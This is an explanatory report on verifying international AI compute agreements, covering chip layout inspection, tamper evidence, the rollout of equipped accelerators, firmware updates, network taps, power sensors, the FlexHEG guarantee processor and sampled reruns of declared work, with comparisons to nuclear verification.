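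An accelerator has so many transistors that even a small error rate is a problem. An H100 has 80 billion, so a scanner that misread one in a billion would produce 80 false alarms, and someone would have to explain each one. If the engineers ignored small differences to reduce the false alarms, they might also miss a small hidden circuit.

The vendor would have to show the chip's complete layout, one of its most valuable secrets, to a rival state's engineers or to a laboratory that both states trust. As with a warhead, a more thorough inspection reveals more. But the secret belongs to a company, which may be neither the host nor the inspector and may have little to gain from the agreement. Once a layout passed inspection, engineers could check other chips of the same design against it, but they would have to start again with the next generation.

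### Small open blocks

Another remedy is to reduce the circuitry that both sides have to understand. Baker and colleagues call for open-source hardware designs, thoroughly tested by outside experts, to handle a chip's security functions. Ansari mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two published designs for a small unit that checks whether the rest of a system can be trusted. Petrie proposes a block of at most 40,000 transistors, about nine times as many as a 6502 processor has, so a team of experts could plausibly check all of it. Ansari doubts that 40,000 will be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks.

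Publishing a block's design doesn't show that the factory built it correctly, or that the billions of transistors around it can't bypass it. The inspecting party would still have to scan the block and its connections, which is a much smaller job than scanning and understanding the whole chip. The vendor would also have to adopt the block, preferably keeping it unchanged across chip generations.

*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) observes that early design and purchasing decisions can make later authentication fairly straightforward or very difficult. A chip vendor must make these decisions before freezing the design, possibly years before states agree on a treaty.

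### Tamper evidence and three kinds of adversary

Ansari argues that the protection a governance feature needs depends on who is likely to attack it, so it doesn't have to withstand every attack. He distinguishes three tiers of adversary.

| Tier | Likely methods | Realistic standard of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Mostly software: changing firmware, disguising workloads or exploiting mistakes in licence checks | Properly enforced firmware signatures and start-up checks, which largely exist already |
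| 2. Well-funded groups outside government, working where the authorities tolerate them | Physical attacks on selected chips | Cheating costs more than complying |
| 3. States with specialised laboratories | Opening and altering individual chips, or compromising the supply chain | Tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later |

For states, Ansari recommends tamper evidence instead of tamper-proofing. An IAEA seal, for example, shows that someone has opened a container but doesn't prevent them from opening it. A state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to do this to thousands of chips, one at a time.

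Tamper evidence also makes sampling more useful. If a host opened 5,000 chips out of 100,000 and couldn't hide the marks, inspectors who checked 59 randomly chosen chips would again have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been opened. They could look for broken seals or damaged packaging first and dismantle only the suspicious chips.

None of this helps much if a state has compromised the supply chain, which Ansari considers the more serious threat. A backdoor added during design, manufacturing or packaging can spread to an entire production run without anyone opening a finished chip. The inspecting party would need a layout check or a factory it trusted. Tamper evidence is therefore most useful when the host only buys the chips, and much weaker when the host also controls the company that designs them or the factory that makes them, as China might with its domestic accelerators.

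### Daley's warning about better monitoring

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that even if engineers solved these problems, better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare all AI training runs above a certain size. To check the declarations, each side would want to know how many chips the other has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Years later, better AI systems could extract even more from stored records.

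Daley expects the host's fear of spying to start a vicious circle. The host restricts the data, which leaves the inspecting party less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which give the host more reason to fear spying.

The main historical example is the negotiation of a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Such a dispute can therefore block an agreement, but later events suggest that it can be overcome. It took 25 years and a change in the political climate, but by 1988 the two states were measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

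Information barriers are the best technical evidence against the argument. A device with three lights, each either red or green, can show only eight results, no matter how good the detector or the analyst is, so engineers can improve the measurement without revealing more. This holds only if the tests stay fixed. If inspectors could choose a new minimum mass for each measurement of the same object, ten measurements could narrow the true mass to about a thousandth of the original range.

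Daley's argument is stronger for accelerators, because monitoring would be continuous. A daily pass-or-fail check on 100,000 chips would produce 36.5 million results a year. Even if every reported result is a pass, missing results could show when a data centre had an outage or took chips out of service. Daley warns that such patterns can reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. The host could instead send one combined result a month, but the inspecting party might then discover a forbidden training run only after it had finished.

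Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means the host should be able to separate the answer about compliance from other information and confirm what the inspecting party has collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this to be possible for AI computing against a determined state. Some leakage is unavoidable, and no technical rule can limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

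Engineers cannot decide how much certainty is enough. If 1,000 chips in a shipment of 100,000 have been altered, inspectors would have to dismantle about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, and about 460 for a 99 per cent chance. An opponent of the agreement could then ask for 99.9 per cent. Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

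## Reaching and repairing the installed fleet

Most of the work on a nuclear verification device like the Norwegian-British container reader is over by the time two states first use it in a real inspection. A dismantlement site needs only a few copies, and the laboratory that built the first one can build the rest. The first use of a governance feature may be an official relying on a report from one group of new chips, while millions of older accelerators can't produce such a report. Expanding coverage from there can take longer than designing the chip did.

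### The test-ban network

The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the one nuclear deployment large enough for a comparison. The treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, provides for 337 facilities in 89 countries: 321 stations that detect the shock waves, sound and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions, and 16 laboratories that analyse samples. CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, is building the network. It certifies a station when the equipment meets all the technical requirements, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

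The first facilities passed certification in 2000, and *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* describes rapid progress over the following years. The status maps in CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2017, 2019) show how it slowed. CTBTO's *CTBT verification system hits 300 certified facilities!*, CTBTO (2023) and the latest annual report give the later numbers.

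| Date | Facilities certified | Share of the 337 planned |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 289 | 86% |
| March 2019 | 297 | 88% |
| December 2019 | 300 | 89% |
| 2022 | 304 | 90% |
| December 2025 | 307 | 91% |

The CTBTO certified about 17 facilities a year up to September 2017 and about two a year after that. At the earlier pace, it would have finished the remaining 48 in less than three years. Eight years later, 30 are still uncertified, and work on 13 of the stations hasn't started. Some sites seem to have moved from construction back to planning, because between the two maps the number under construction fell from 16 to 6 while the number in planning rose from 17 to 25.

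Many of the sites are remote, which makes construction and transport difficult. CTBTO also needs each host country's cooperation, but only 50 of the 89 have signed an agreement covering matters such as maintenance and exemption from customs duties, and only 42 of those are in force. In 2025 CTBTO sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries, so slow customs clearance can delay repairs as well as new stations. The network also has no firm deadline, because it has to be ready when the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by all 44 states on a fixed list, and some have yet to ratify.

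The early stations are wearing out. By 2022, the CTBTO was warning that many facilities were near the end of their lives. In 2025, more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support, while the CTBTO certified only one new station. Certified stations also differ in what they can do. The plan includes 40 systems for detecting radioactive noble gases, which can escape from an underground test, and the CTBTO has certified 26 of them.

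The incomplete network still works well, and Baker counts it among the verification systems with no known major failure. The waves from an explosion reach many stations, so the others can partly make up for a missing one. AI chips offer no such backup, because accurate reports from one chip reveal nothing about what an unequipped chip in the next building is doing. Coverage of 91 per cent is therefore worth much less for chips than for seismic stations.

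### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Chips are easier to deploy than monitoring stations because customers install new accelerators at their own expense, so nobody has to negotiate a site for each one. How quickly the chips spread depends mainly on how fast the fleet grows.

Suppose the fleet has *N* chips when the first equipped ones arrive, and it grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it has *N* × *gᵗ* chips. If owners retire nothing and every new chip carries the feature, the original *N* are the only ones without it. Coverage is then

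*C* = 1 − *g*⁻ᵗ,

and the time needed to reach a share *s* is

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g*.

According to *Data Insights*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. At that rate, coverage would reach 62 per cent after one year, 85 per cent after two years and 90 per cent after 2.4 years.

This calculation weights each chip by its computing power. The number of chips grows more slowly, because new chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that total chips sold rose from about 9.2 million at the end of September 2024 to 19.3 million a year later, a factor of 2.1, while their total computing power grew by a factor of 3.3. Both factors are probably slightly too high, because the records for most vendors other than Nvidia and Google begin only in 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number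 of chips in the largest AI systems and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so the computing power of these systems also grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

The computing power of the unequipped chips determines how large a forbidden training run they could support, and the number of chips determines how many objects inspectors have to find, count and seal.

Owners also retire chips. If they retire a fraction *d* of the old chips each year while the fleet as a whole still grows by *g*, coverage becomes

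*C* = 1 − ((1 − *d*)/*g*)ᵗ.

The last column of the table assumes that *d* is 20 per cent.

| Annual growth | Coverage after 1, 2 and 3 years, no retirement | Years to 90%, no retirement | Years to 90%, with retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (latest figure for computing power) | 62%, 85%, 94% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2.1 (number of chips, year to September 2025) | 52%, 77%, 89% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 1.6 (number of chips in the largest systems) | 38%, 61%, 76% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
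| 1.2 (hypothetical slowdown) | 17%, 31%, 42% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| 1.0 (no growth) | 0%, 0%, 0% | Never | 10.3 |

The retirement rate is only an assumption. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact figures are controversial. Chips are also unlikely to be retired so evenly. Those shipped in the past two years provide a large majority of the world's computing power, so if every chip lasted exactly five years, most of that computing power would still be in use three years later and would then be retired quickly.

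Fast growth makes these details less important, but it may not last. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the fleet's annual growth slipped from 2.6-fold to 2.3-fold, new chips would take 2.8 years instead of 2.4 to make up 90 per cent of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year and that rapid growth is not guaranteed after 2026.

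### Delays in a real rollout

The formula assumes that every new chip carries the feature from the first day, but vendors keep selling the previous generation for a while. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell made up about 17 per cent of the data-centre GPUs Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, when it began shipping in volume, and 43, 63 and 86 per cent over the next three quarters. If a feature had started with Blackwell, Nvidia would have sold roughly half a year's worth of chips without it during the changeover.

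Buyers also need time to install the chips they buy. By the end of 2025, vendors had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of only 12 to 16 million was running, depending on whether installation took two quarters or one. With both delays, the 2.4 years become a little over three, counted from the first shipment. That is somewhat shorter than the four-year estimate for wide deployment that Ansari relays.

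A bigger problem is that several companies make accelerators. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. If only a share *p* of new computing power carries the feature, coverage is *p*(1 − *g*⁻ᵗ), which can never exceed *p*. If only Nvidia took part, coverage would be about 57 per cent after three years and level off near 60 per cent.

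### Limits on buying chips

An agreement to slow AI development might limit how many chips each side can buy, which would also slow the replacement of old chips. If no chips were retired and the limit reduced annual growth from a factor of 2.6 to 1.2, reaching 90 per cent coverage would take 12.6 years instead of 2.4. Owners would probably also retire fewer chips, since they could no longer replace them freely.

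Coverage therefore depends heavily on which measure comes first. If every new chip carried the feature for three years before a complete freeze on growth, 94 per cent of computing power would be covered when the freeze began. If the freeze came first and owners replaced a fifth of their remaining old chips each year, coverage would reach only 79 per cent after seven years.

Negotiators could reduce this conflict by limiting total computing power without restricting replacement purchases. In Epoch AI's data, one Blackwell B200 has the same peak capacity in a common 8-bit number format as eight A100s. It costs about $37,000 and draws at most 1,200 watts, compared with 3,200 for the eight A100s. An owner who is short of electricity might welcome that exchange. Replacing H100s is less attractive, because a B200 has only about two and a half times the capacity of an H100.

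### What old chips can still do

Coverage is the percentage of chips that are equipped, so it can rise even if the number of unequipped chips stays the same. Suppose a host starts with a million unequipped chips, retires 20 per cent of the remaining ones each year, and adds enough equipped chips to multiply its total fleet by 1.6 each year. After three years, coverage is 87.5 per cent, but 512,000 unequipped chips remain.

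Inspectors can count chip-hours to judge whether the unmonitored chips are enough for a violation. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with possible systemic risk. If an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, a run of that size needs about 70 million chip-hours. A host with 50,000 unmonitored H100s could finish it in two months, and one with about 8,000 could finish it in a year. To rule out a year-long run in a fleet of a million H100s, inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chips.

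Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to verify compliance by accounting for chip-hours. The host keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check the entries. The host must then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They warn that one large training run could be split across sites with around 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

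The old chips therefore need separate measures. Inspectors could count and register them, and install cameras to show that none leave the building. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if the host gave access. Inspectors would then know where the chips are, but not what they are computing. The host could also retire old chips under supervision or fit them with add-on devices.

All these measures depend on a complete register of installed chips. Sales records would help, but a vendor's total doesn't show who has the chips now, and smuggled chips would appear under the wrong owner or country. The longer states wait to start the register, the more chips they will have to trace through resales, repairs and bankruptcies.

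### Repairing instruments and updating firmware

When only a few instruments are in use, the two sides can bring them all back to a laboratory. They can also stop inspections until they trust the corrected version, although a long interruption might benefit a host that is hiding something. Even the test-ban network is small enough for the CTBTO to deal with stations individually. It reviews a station's certification again after a major equipment change, and in 2025 it completed such reviews for ten stations and one noble gas system.

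A vendor can publish firmware that fixes a flaw in all its chips on the same day, but the owners have to install it. Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. If 98 per cent of them were updated within a month, 140,000 would still have the flaw. Some of their owners would be waiting for a convenient time to restart their machines, and a few might prefer the old version because it was easier to evade.

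Attestation gives the inspecting party an advantage that nuclear inspectors never had. A chip can report which firmware it is running, so the inspecting party can count the updated chips remotely and follow up on the others. But if the flaw is in attestation itself and lets a host falsify the reported version, the report can't be trusted, and someone may have to examine the machines in person.

Both sides also have to accept the new firmware. If they have a trusted copy of the previous version, engineers can compare the two and focus on the changes. But the host wants to close a security hole quickly, while the inspecting party wants time to check that the update doesn't introduce a new one. An 18-month review, like the one the Trilateral Initiative considered for its equipment, would leave a known weakness open far too long. The sides would need to agree in advance on an emergency procedure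 for using an update before the full review is finished.

A software update can itself disable a restriction on a chip. Nvidia introduced a limit on cryptocurrency mining on a graphics card in February 2021, and within three weeks it accidentally released a developer driver that disabled the limit. An inspecting party would therefore have to trust the vendor's procedure for releasing software as well as the chip's design.

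The case also shows why a mistake like this is hard to undo. A company can withdraw a faulty driver and publish a corrected one, but it can't delete the copies that customers have saved. Miners had an incentive to keep the faulty version, as would a host that wanted to break an agreement. If the company makes new cards refuse the faulty driver, the limit works again on those cards, but cards already sold can still run that driver. Gaming cards were not part of a verification system, so nobody was checking which driver each customer used. With reliable attestation, an inspecting party could at least have identified the cards that still ran the faulty version.

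### When the flaw is in the silicon

Some flaws are in circuits that firmware can't change or bypass. The vendor then has to correct the design, and the corrected chips have to build up their share of the fleet from zero. In the earlier hypothetical schedule, a request that arrived a month after the design freeze led to shipments 26 months later. At the current growth in computing power, the corrected chips would need another 29 months to provide 90 per cent of total computing power, so the repair would take more than four and a half years. If the vendor could fix the fault by changing only the wiring between existing gates, it might save a year or more.

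The fleet's computing power would grow almost eightfold during the 26-month wait. If the vendor kept selling the flawed design, about seven-eighths of that power would come from chips sold after someone had discovered the flaw. Stopping sales would prevent this, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about $39 billion worth of AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, and at that rate a 26-month halt would cost it more than $300 billion in sales. The vendor would therefore have a strong reason to argue that the flaw is minor.

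A vendor can limit the damage from mistakes by keeping the fixed part of the feature small and putting the rest in firmware. The fixed circuit might only store a key and check signatures, while updatable software decides what to measure and report. The vendor can then fix most mistakes with an update, but whoever controls the updates has more power over the chip. Both sides would therefore have to approve each update. Otherwise, the host could reasonably fear that a rival's vendor might turn a location check into something more intrusive.

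Until corrected chips arrive, inspectors have to treat the flawed ones as if they had never carried the feature. Discovering one flaw could reduce coverage from 90 per cent to almost nothing in a day, and the states would again depend on registers, cameras and equipment outside the chip.

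## Monitoring devices added beside the chip

An add-on device can monitor accelerators that a host already owns, so its developers don't have to wait for a chipmaker's next design freeze. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that equipment built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to become standard at the forefront of AI development. They allow one to four years to add it to all the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones. They expect an add-on version to be deployed within two to four years if it fits easily into existing machines. Only the estimate for built-in equipment includes time to replace old chips, but an add-on device can be attached to those chips too.

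### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. In the simplest version, a splitter diverts part of the light in an optical fibre to a second fibre, while the rest continues to its destination. A small processor on the second fibre records the time, calculates a hash of the data and signs the result. A hash is a short number calculated so that the same data always produce the same hash and nobody can feasibly find different data that match it. The inspecting party receives the hashes, the times and some addressing information. The host keeps the data and must produce them if the inspecting party later asks about a particular hash.

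In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends starting with the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Every instruction to the chips and every result has to pass through these cables, unless somebody lays another cable or carries a disk out. The amount of data is also fairly small. Cankaya calculates that a group of 256 H100s generates about 385,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second when it answers users' questions. With formatting, each token is about 250 bytes, so the group sends out 0.77 gigabits a second, and a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 gigabits a second. Even with a hundred times as much traffic, the tap hardware would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

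A host could still hide messages in the timing of data packets or in their headers, which carry addresses and other routing information. An active tap can limit this by receiving each packet, rewriting its header and sending it on after a controlled delay. Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits a second could still get through, but nobody has confirmed this on real traffic. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years. But a forbidden model running inside the data centre could send out its answers at about 12 letters a second.

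Taps between the chips would make a hidden job harder to run, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. This traffic is far too large to store in full, so inspectors would have to record random samples. Cankaya puts the cost at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's total, depending on which links the inspectors tap.

The splitter works only on optical fibre, and many of the fastest links are copper. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs by copper cable. To tap those links, engineers would need help from the maker of the rack's switches or from a maker of retimers, the chips that clean up signals on copper cables. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. Google's accelerators pose a similar problem on a larger scale, because more than 9,000 of them can work together in one pod. A host could complete a training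 run without sending any data past a tap placed between pods.

### Hashing at 400 gigabits a second

*Network Traffic Hashing*, published in July 2026 by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports tests of the hashing step at the speed of a real data-centre link. Amodo's engineers sent artificial traffic from one server to another at up to 400 gigabits a second. The receiving server, which had a 32-core processor, hashed each packet as it arrived.

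They first had to choose the length of the hash. If a hash can take *N* possible values, two different packets will on average first produce the same one after about

*k* = √(π*N*/2)

packets. A 400-gigabit link can carry 595 million of the smallest packets a second. At that rate, a 64-bit hash would produce its first accidental match after about nine seconds, whereas a 128-bit hash would take about 1,200 years. Amodo therefore ruled out 64 bits.

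The server could hash everything it received, using either of two 128-bit methods, when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. It fell behind when packets were 64 bytes because it had to set up many more hashes. Large packets are common in AI data centres, so this may matter little in normal use, but a host could deliberately send small packets to overload the recorder.

The main obstacle is the number of links. One server for each of 10,000 links would fill a large part of a data centre. Amodo tried a more compact network processor, Nvidia's BlueField-3, but its hashing hardware reached only about 162 gigabits a second because each packet had to pass through memory twice. The engineers concluded that some verification plans will probably need specialised chips. They plan to try field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Stock exchanges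 already use FPGA-based taps to record trading, and Cankaya reports that Germany's exchange has installed dozens.

### Power sensors

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as electricity use. The readings show how hard the chips are working, and a host can't easily falsify them without altering the wiring or the sensor. Inspectors can compare the measured power with what the declared jobs should have used.

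Suppose inspectors predict that the declared jobs will draw 100 megawatts, and the meters show 104. The extra four megawatts could be running about 3,300 B200s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a year, or the prediction may have been 4 per cent too low. In a large data centre, a small error in predicting power use can therefore hide a serious violation.

A host could also declare a wasteful program, secretly run an efficient version of it, and use the time saved for something else. The total power use would still match the declaration. To catch this, inspectors need to know how efficiently the declared job could have run on those chips, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. That efficiency changes with each new chip and often with each new version of the software.

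### The FlexHEG guarantee processor

In a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious add-on called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). A small open-source "guarantee processor" would sit beside the accelerator in an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. It would check the accelerator's work against an agreed rule and issue a signed certificate, so the model and its training data would never have to leave the machine. It could also block work that breaks the rule.

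Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the data centre's wider network, is the most promising part for a third party to modify or replace. Amazon already uses its own controllers in some Nvidia systems, so this part doesn't have to come from the accelerator's vendor. All traffic to and from the wider network would pass through the modified controller, which could also encrypt that traffic so that only approved chips can read it. A server's management module might be simpler to replace, but a host could falsify its readings more easily because the module isn't on the main data path.

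Petrie and Aarne describe how such controllers could count the operations behind a model. Each controller keeps a table listing each chip that has contributed to its data and how many operations that chip has performed. When a chip sends data, its controller attaches the table, and the receiving controller keeps the higher number for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, chip A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With separate entries, it gets the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the table would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange.

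The modified controller couldn't monitor traffic between neighbouring GPUs, because that traffic doesn't pass through it. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs but only 128 with the wider network. The controller could also read the accelerator's memory directly, but a sophisticated host might falsify what it reads. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked such reads by other companies' devices. This feature, which protects customers' secrets, could therefore stop an add-on device from working unless Nvidia changed it.

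The enclosure is a separate engineering problem. Companies have protected small cryptographic processors with enclosures for decades, and Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest American security certification. An enclosure for a B200 also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Putting many accelerators in one enclosure simplifies the design, but then technicians can't replace a broken chip without breaking the seal. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

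### Rerunning samples of declared work

Taps and sensors can show that a data centre was busy and that certain data passed through it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains how inspectors can check the host's description of the work by repeating some of it on a small trusted cluster. The host stores the original data, and the inspecting party chooses a random sample of the hashes recorded by the taps. The host then enters the matching data into the cluster, which repeats the computation and reports only an agreed result, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

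The cluster that inspectors use to repeat a data centre's computations can be much smaller than the data centre itself. If they repeat one computation in a thousand from a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, they need about 100 accelerators of similar speed. As with dismantled chips, a random sample of 59 records gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that has falsified 5 per cent of them. Inspectors can check many more records than chips, because repeating a computation destroys nothing.

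The cluster works like an information barrier, but it contains the same kind of complex chips that make an accelerator hard to trust. The *System overview* therefore recommends repeating the work on separate equipment and comparing the results. Inspectors can rerun a digital computation with the same inputs, whereas every measurement of plutonium contains random noise.

Repeating an AI computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. Cankaya suggests storing some of the intermediate numbers themselves, so that inspectors can accept small differences, or recording the exact software and conditions of each run. A dishonest host could exploit the tolerance slightly, so the two sides would have to agree how large a difference to accept.

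Inspectors may also want to erase the accelerators' memory periodically, so that no hidden program or model remains. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes first experiments on Nvidia H200s and estimates that wiping a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to overwrite. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes. A monthly wipe would therefore take up more than 3 per cent of the machine's working time with the disks and about 0.1 per cent without them.

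### Comparison with nuclear instruments and chip features

The add-on devices differ in how closely they resemble the nuclear container reader.

| Device | Number needed | Builder | Access to the vendor's design | Dependence on chip generation | Joint inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear container reader | A few per site | State laboratory | Not applicable | None | Both sides can take a copy apart |
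| Tap at the data centre's boundary | Up to a few hundred per site | Network equipment maker | None | Low | Fairly easy, since its task is simple |
| Tap between chips | Thousands per large site | Network equipment maker | None for fibre, vendor's help for copper | High | Fairly easy for one unit, harder for thousands |
| Power sensor | One per rack or power line | Instrument maker | Little | Moderate, since power use changes | Easy |
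| Guarantee processor | Up to one per accelerator | Third party or vendor | Some | High | Possible if the design is open |
| Trusted cluster | One or a few per host | Cluster operator, using vendors' chips | None | High, since it must repeat the same work | Hard, so it relies on comparing results |
| Feature inside the chip | One per accelerator | Vendor | Full | Complete | Hardest |

The boundary tap is the closest match to a nuclear verification device. A specialist firm could build it from standard parts, and an inspecting party could dismantle spare copies. It also reduces the old problem of who handles a device last. The host can put its own splitter on the tap's output, see every bit that goes to the inspecting party, and recalculate the hashes from its own data, so it doesn't have to trust the tap's processor.

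The similarity is weaker for devices closer to the chips. Plutonium emits gamma rays at the same energies every year, so engineers don't have to redesign detectors to keep up with it. But data-centre links are moving from 400 to 800 gigabits a second, and manufacturers began introducing 1,600-gigabit links in 2026. Amodo chose 400 gigabits for its first tests because suitable parts were available, and found that 1,600-gigabit hardware was still scarce. Larger racks wired with copper will also carry more traffic that optical splitters can't reach. A tap designed for one generation may therefore need new electronics for the next, though engineers can start work on it regardless of when a vendor freezes its design.

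The data rates also differ greatly. The detector that Kütt and Glaser connected to their Apple IIe recorded about 2,000 gamma rays a second, while a single 400-gigabit link can carry hundreds of millions of packets a second. A large data centre has thousands of such links, so the builders of a tap need a production line, spare parts and trained installers, which the AVNG's builders never needed.

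### What works and what is still planned

By late 2026, engineers had tested several components separately, but the complete systems were still pilots or plans. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) says the company is building a pilot that combines network taps with rerun computations on a rack of H200s. Amodo's hashing tests used one link and artificial traffic, so they show that a server can record data quickly but do not show that an inspector can detect a forbidden training run.

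Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops verification methods, is working on tests in which an independent team tries to defeat monitoring equipment. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first setup adds this equipment to two servers with eight H100s each and tests three claims about how the host uses them. Lucid can't review the team's plans in advance, and the parties have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. According to Amodo's account, the government pays for the team. Sixteen GPUs are enough to find many weaknesses, but they can't reproduce the traffic or maintenance work of a large data centre.

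Lucid Computing also offers researchers a site in Sunnyvale, California, for testing power, network and physical monitoring. Its *ai infra field guide* describes a single cabinet and doesn't guarantee that it will contain GPUs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from Oxford, describes a design for an active tap at the edge of a cluster. The tap uses optical splitters and jointly generated random numbers so that neither side has to trust the other's processor. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

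| Component | Tested or built | Still proposed or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Hashing at 400 gigabits a second on one link (Amodo Design) | Monitoring thousands of links, and the Oxford gateway |
| Power sensor | A FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements | Reliable comparison with declared work across a data centre |
| Guarantee processor | Related security processors and small enclosures already on sale | A complete FlexHEG device that monitors large training runs |
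| Trusted cluster | First memory-wiping experiments on H200s | Amodo's combined pilot |
| Complete data centre | — | A fully verifiable site |

### RAND's unsolved problems

In a 2025 report published by RAND, Baker and colleagues warn that hosts could still get around both chip features and add-on devices, and they list the problems that remain unsolved. Someone still has to design and manufacture suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures, and build trusted clusters that both sides can guard. Features inside the chip still need a reliable layout check and open security designs that leading vendors adopt.

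Besides better hardware, researchers need a way to establish from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and a test that detects programs or data a host has designed to pass a partial rerun. Amodo's experiments make progress on the tap but don't settle how to interpret its records. Its engineers say the most important remaining question is exactly which parts of the traffic to hash so that the host can reproduce the same data later.

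Combining devices can make cheating harder even if each has weaknesses. A host that hides a training run from the taps must still explain its electricity use and supply records that match the results of a rerun. Baker and colleagues describe the methods as largely independent for this reason. Combining them adds less protection if one flaw affects several of them, for example if the power check and the rerun rely on the same false description of the job.

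### The FlexHEG roadmap and the Institute for Progress proposal

Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme that a third party could run without an accelerator vendor for $10 million to $100 million. It has four projects that can partly run in parallel.

| Project | Main task | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Adapt existing seals, cameras and other tamper-evident methods to accelerators | 2–10 person-years |
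| Guarantee processor | Study existing network controllers and design an open circuit | 12–44 person-years |
| Record of computation | Describe what the accelerators did and check that the description is accurate | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks | Decide from these records whether the work followed the rules | At least 14 person-years |

Together these projects would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts and testing the complete device. A team of 30 could do this in two or three years if none of the projects had to wait for another. Large-scale installation would still need help from the vendor or the data-centre operator, because a faulty network controller could slow or stop an entire cluster.

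The programme originally aimed to have a device ready for wide use by 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that most promising verification technologies had not yet become working prototypes, which makes that goal look unrealistic. It estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, even by optimistic measures. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that May, but it covered a broader range of ways to check AI systems.

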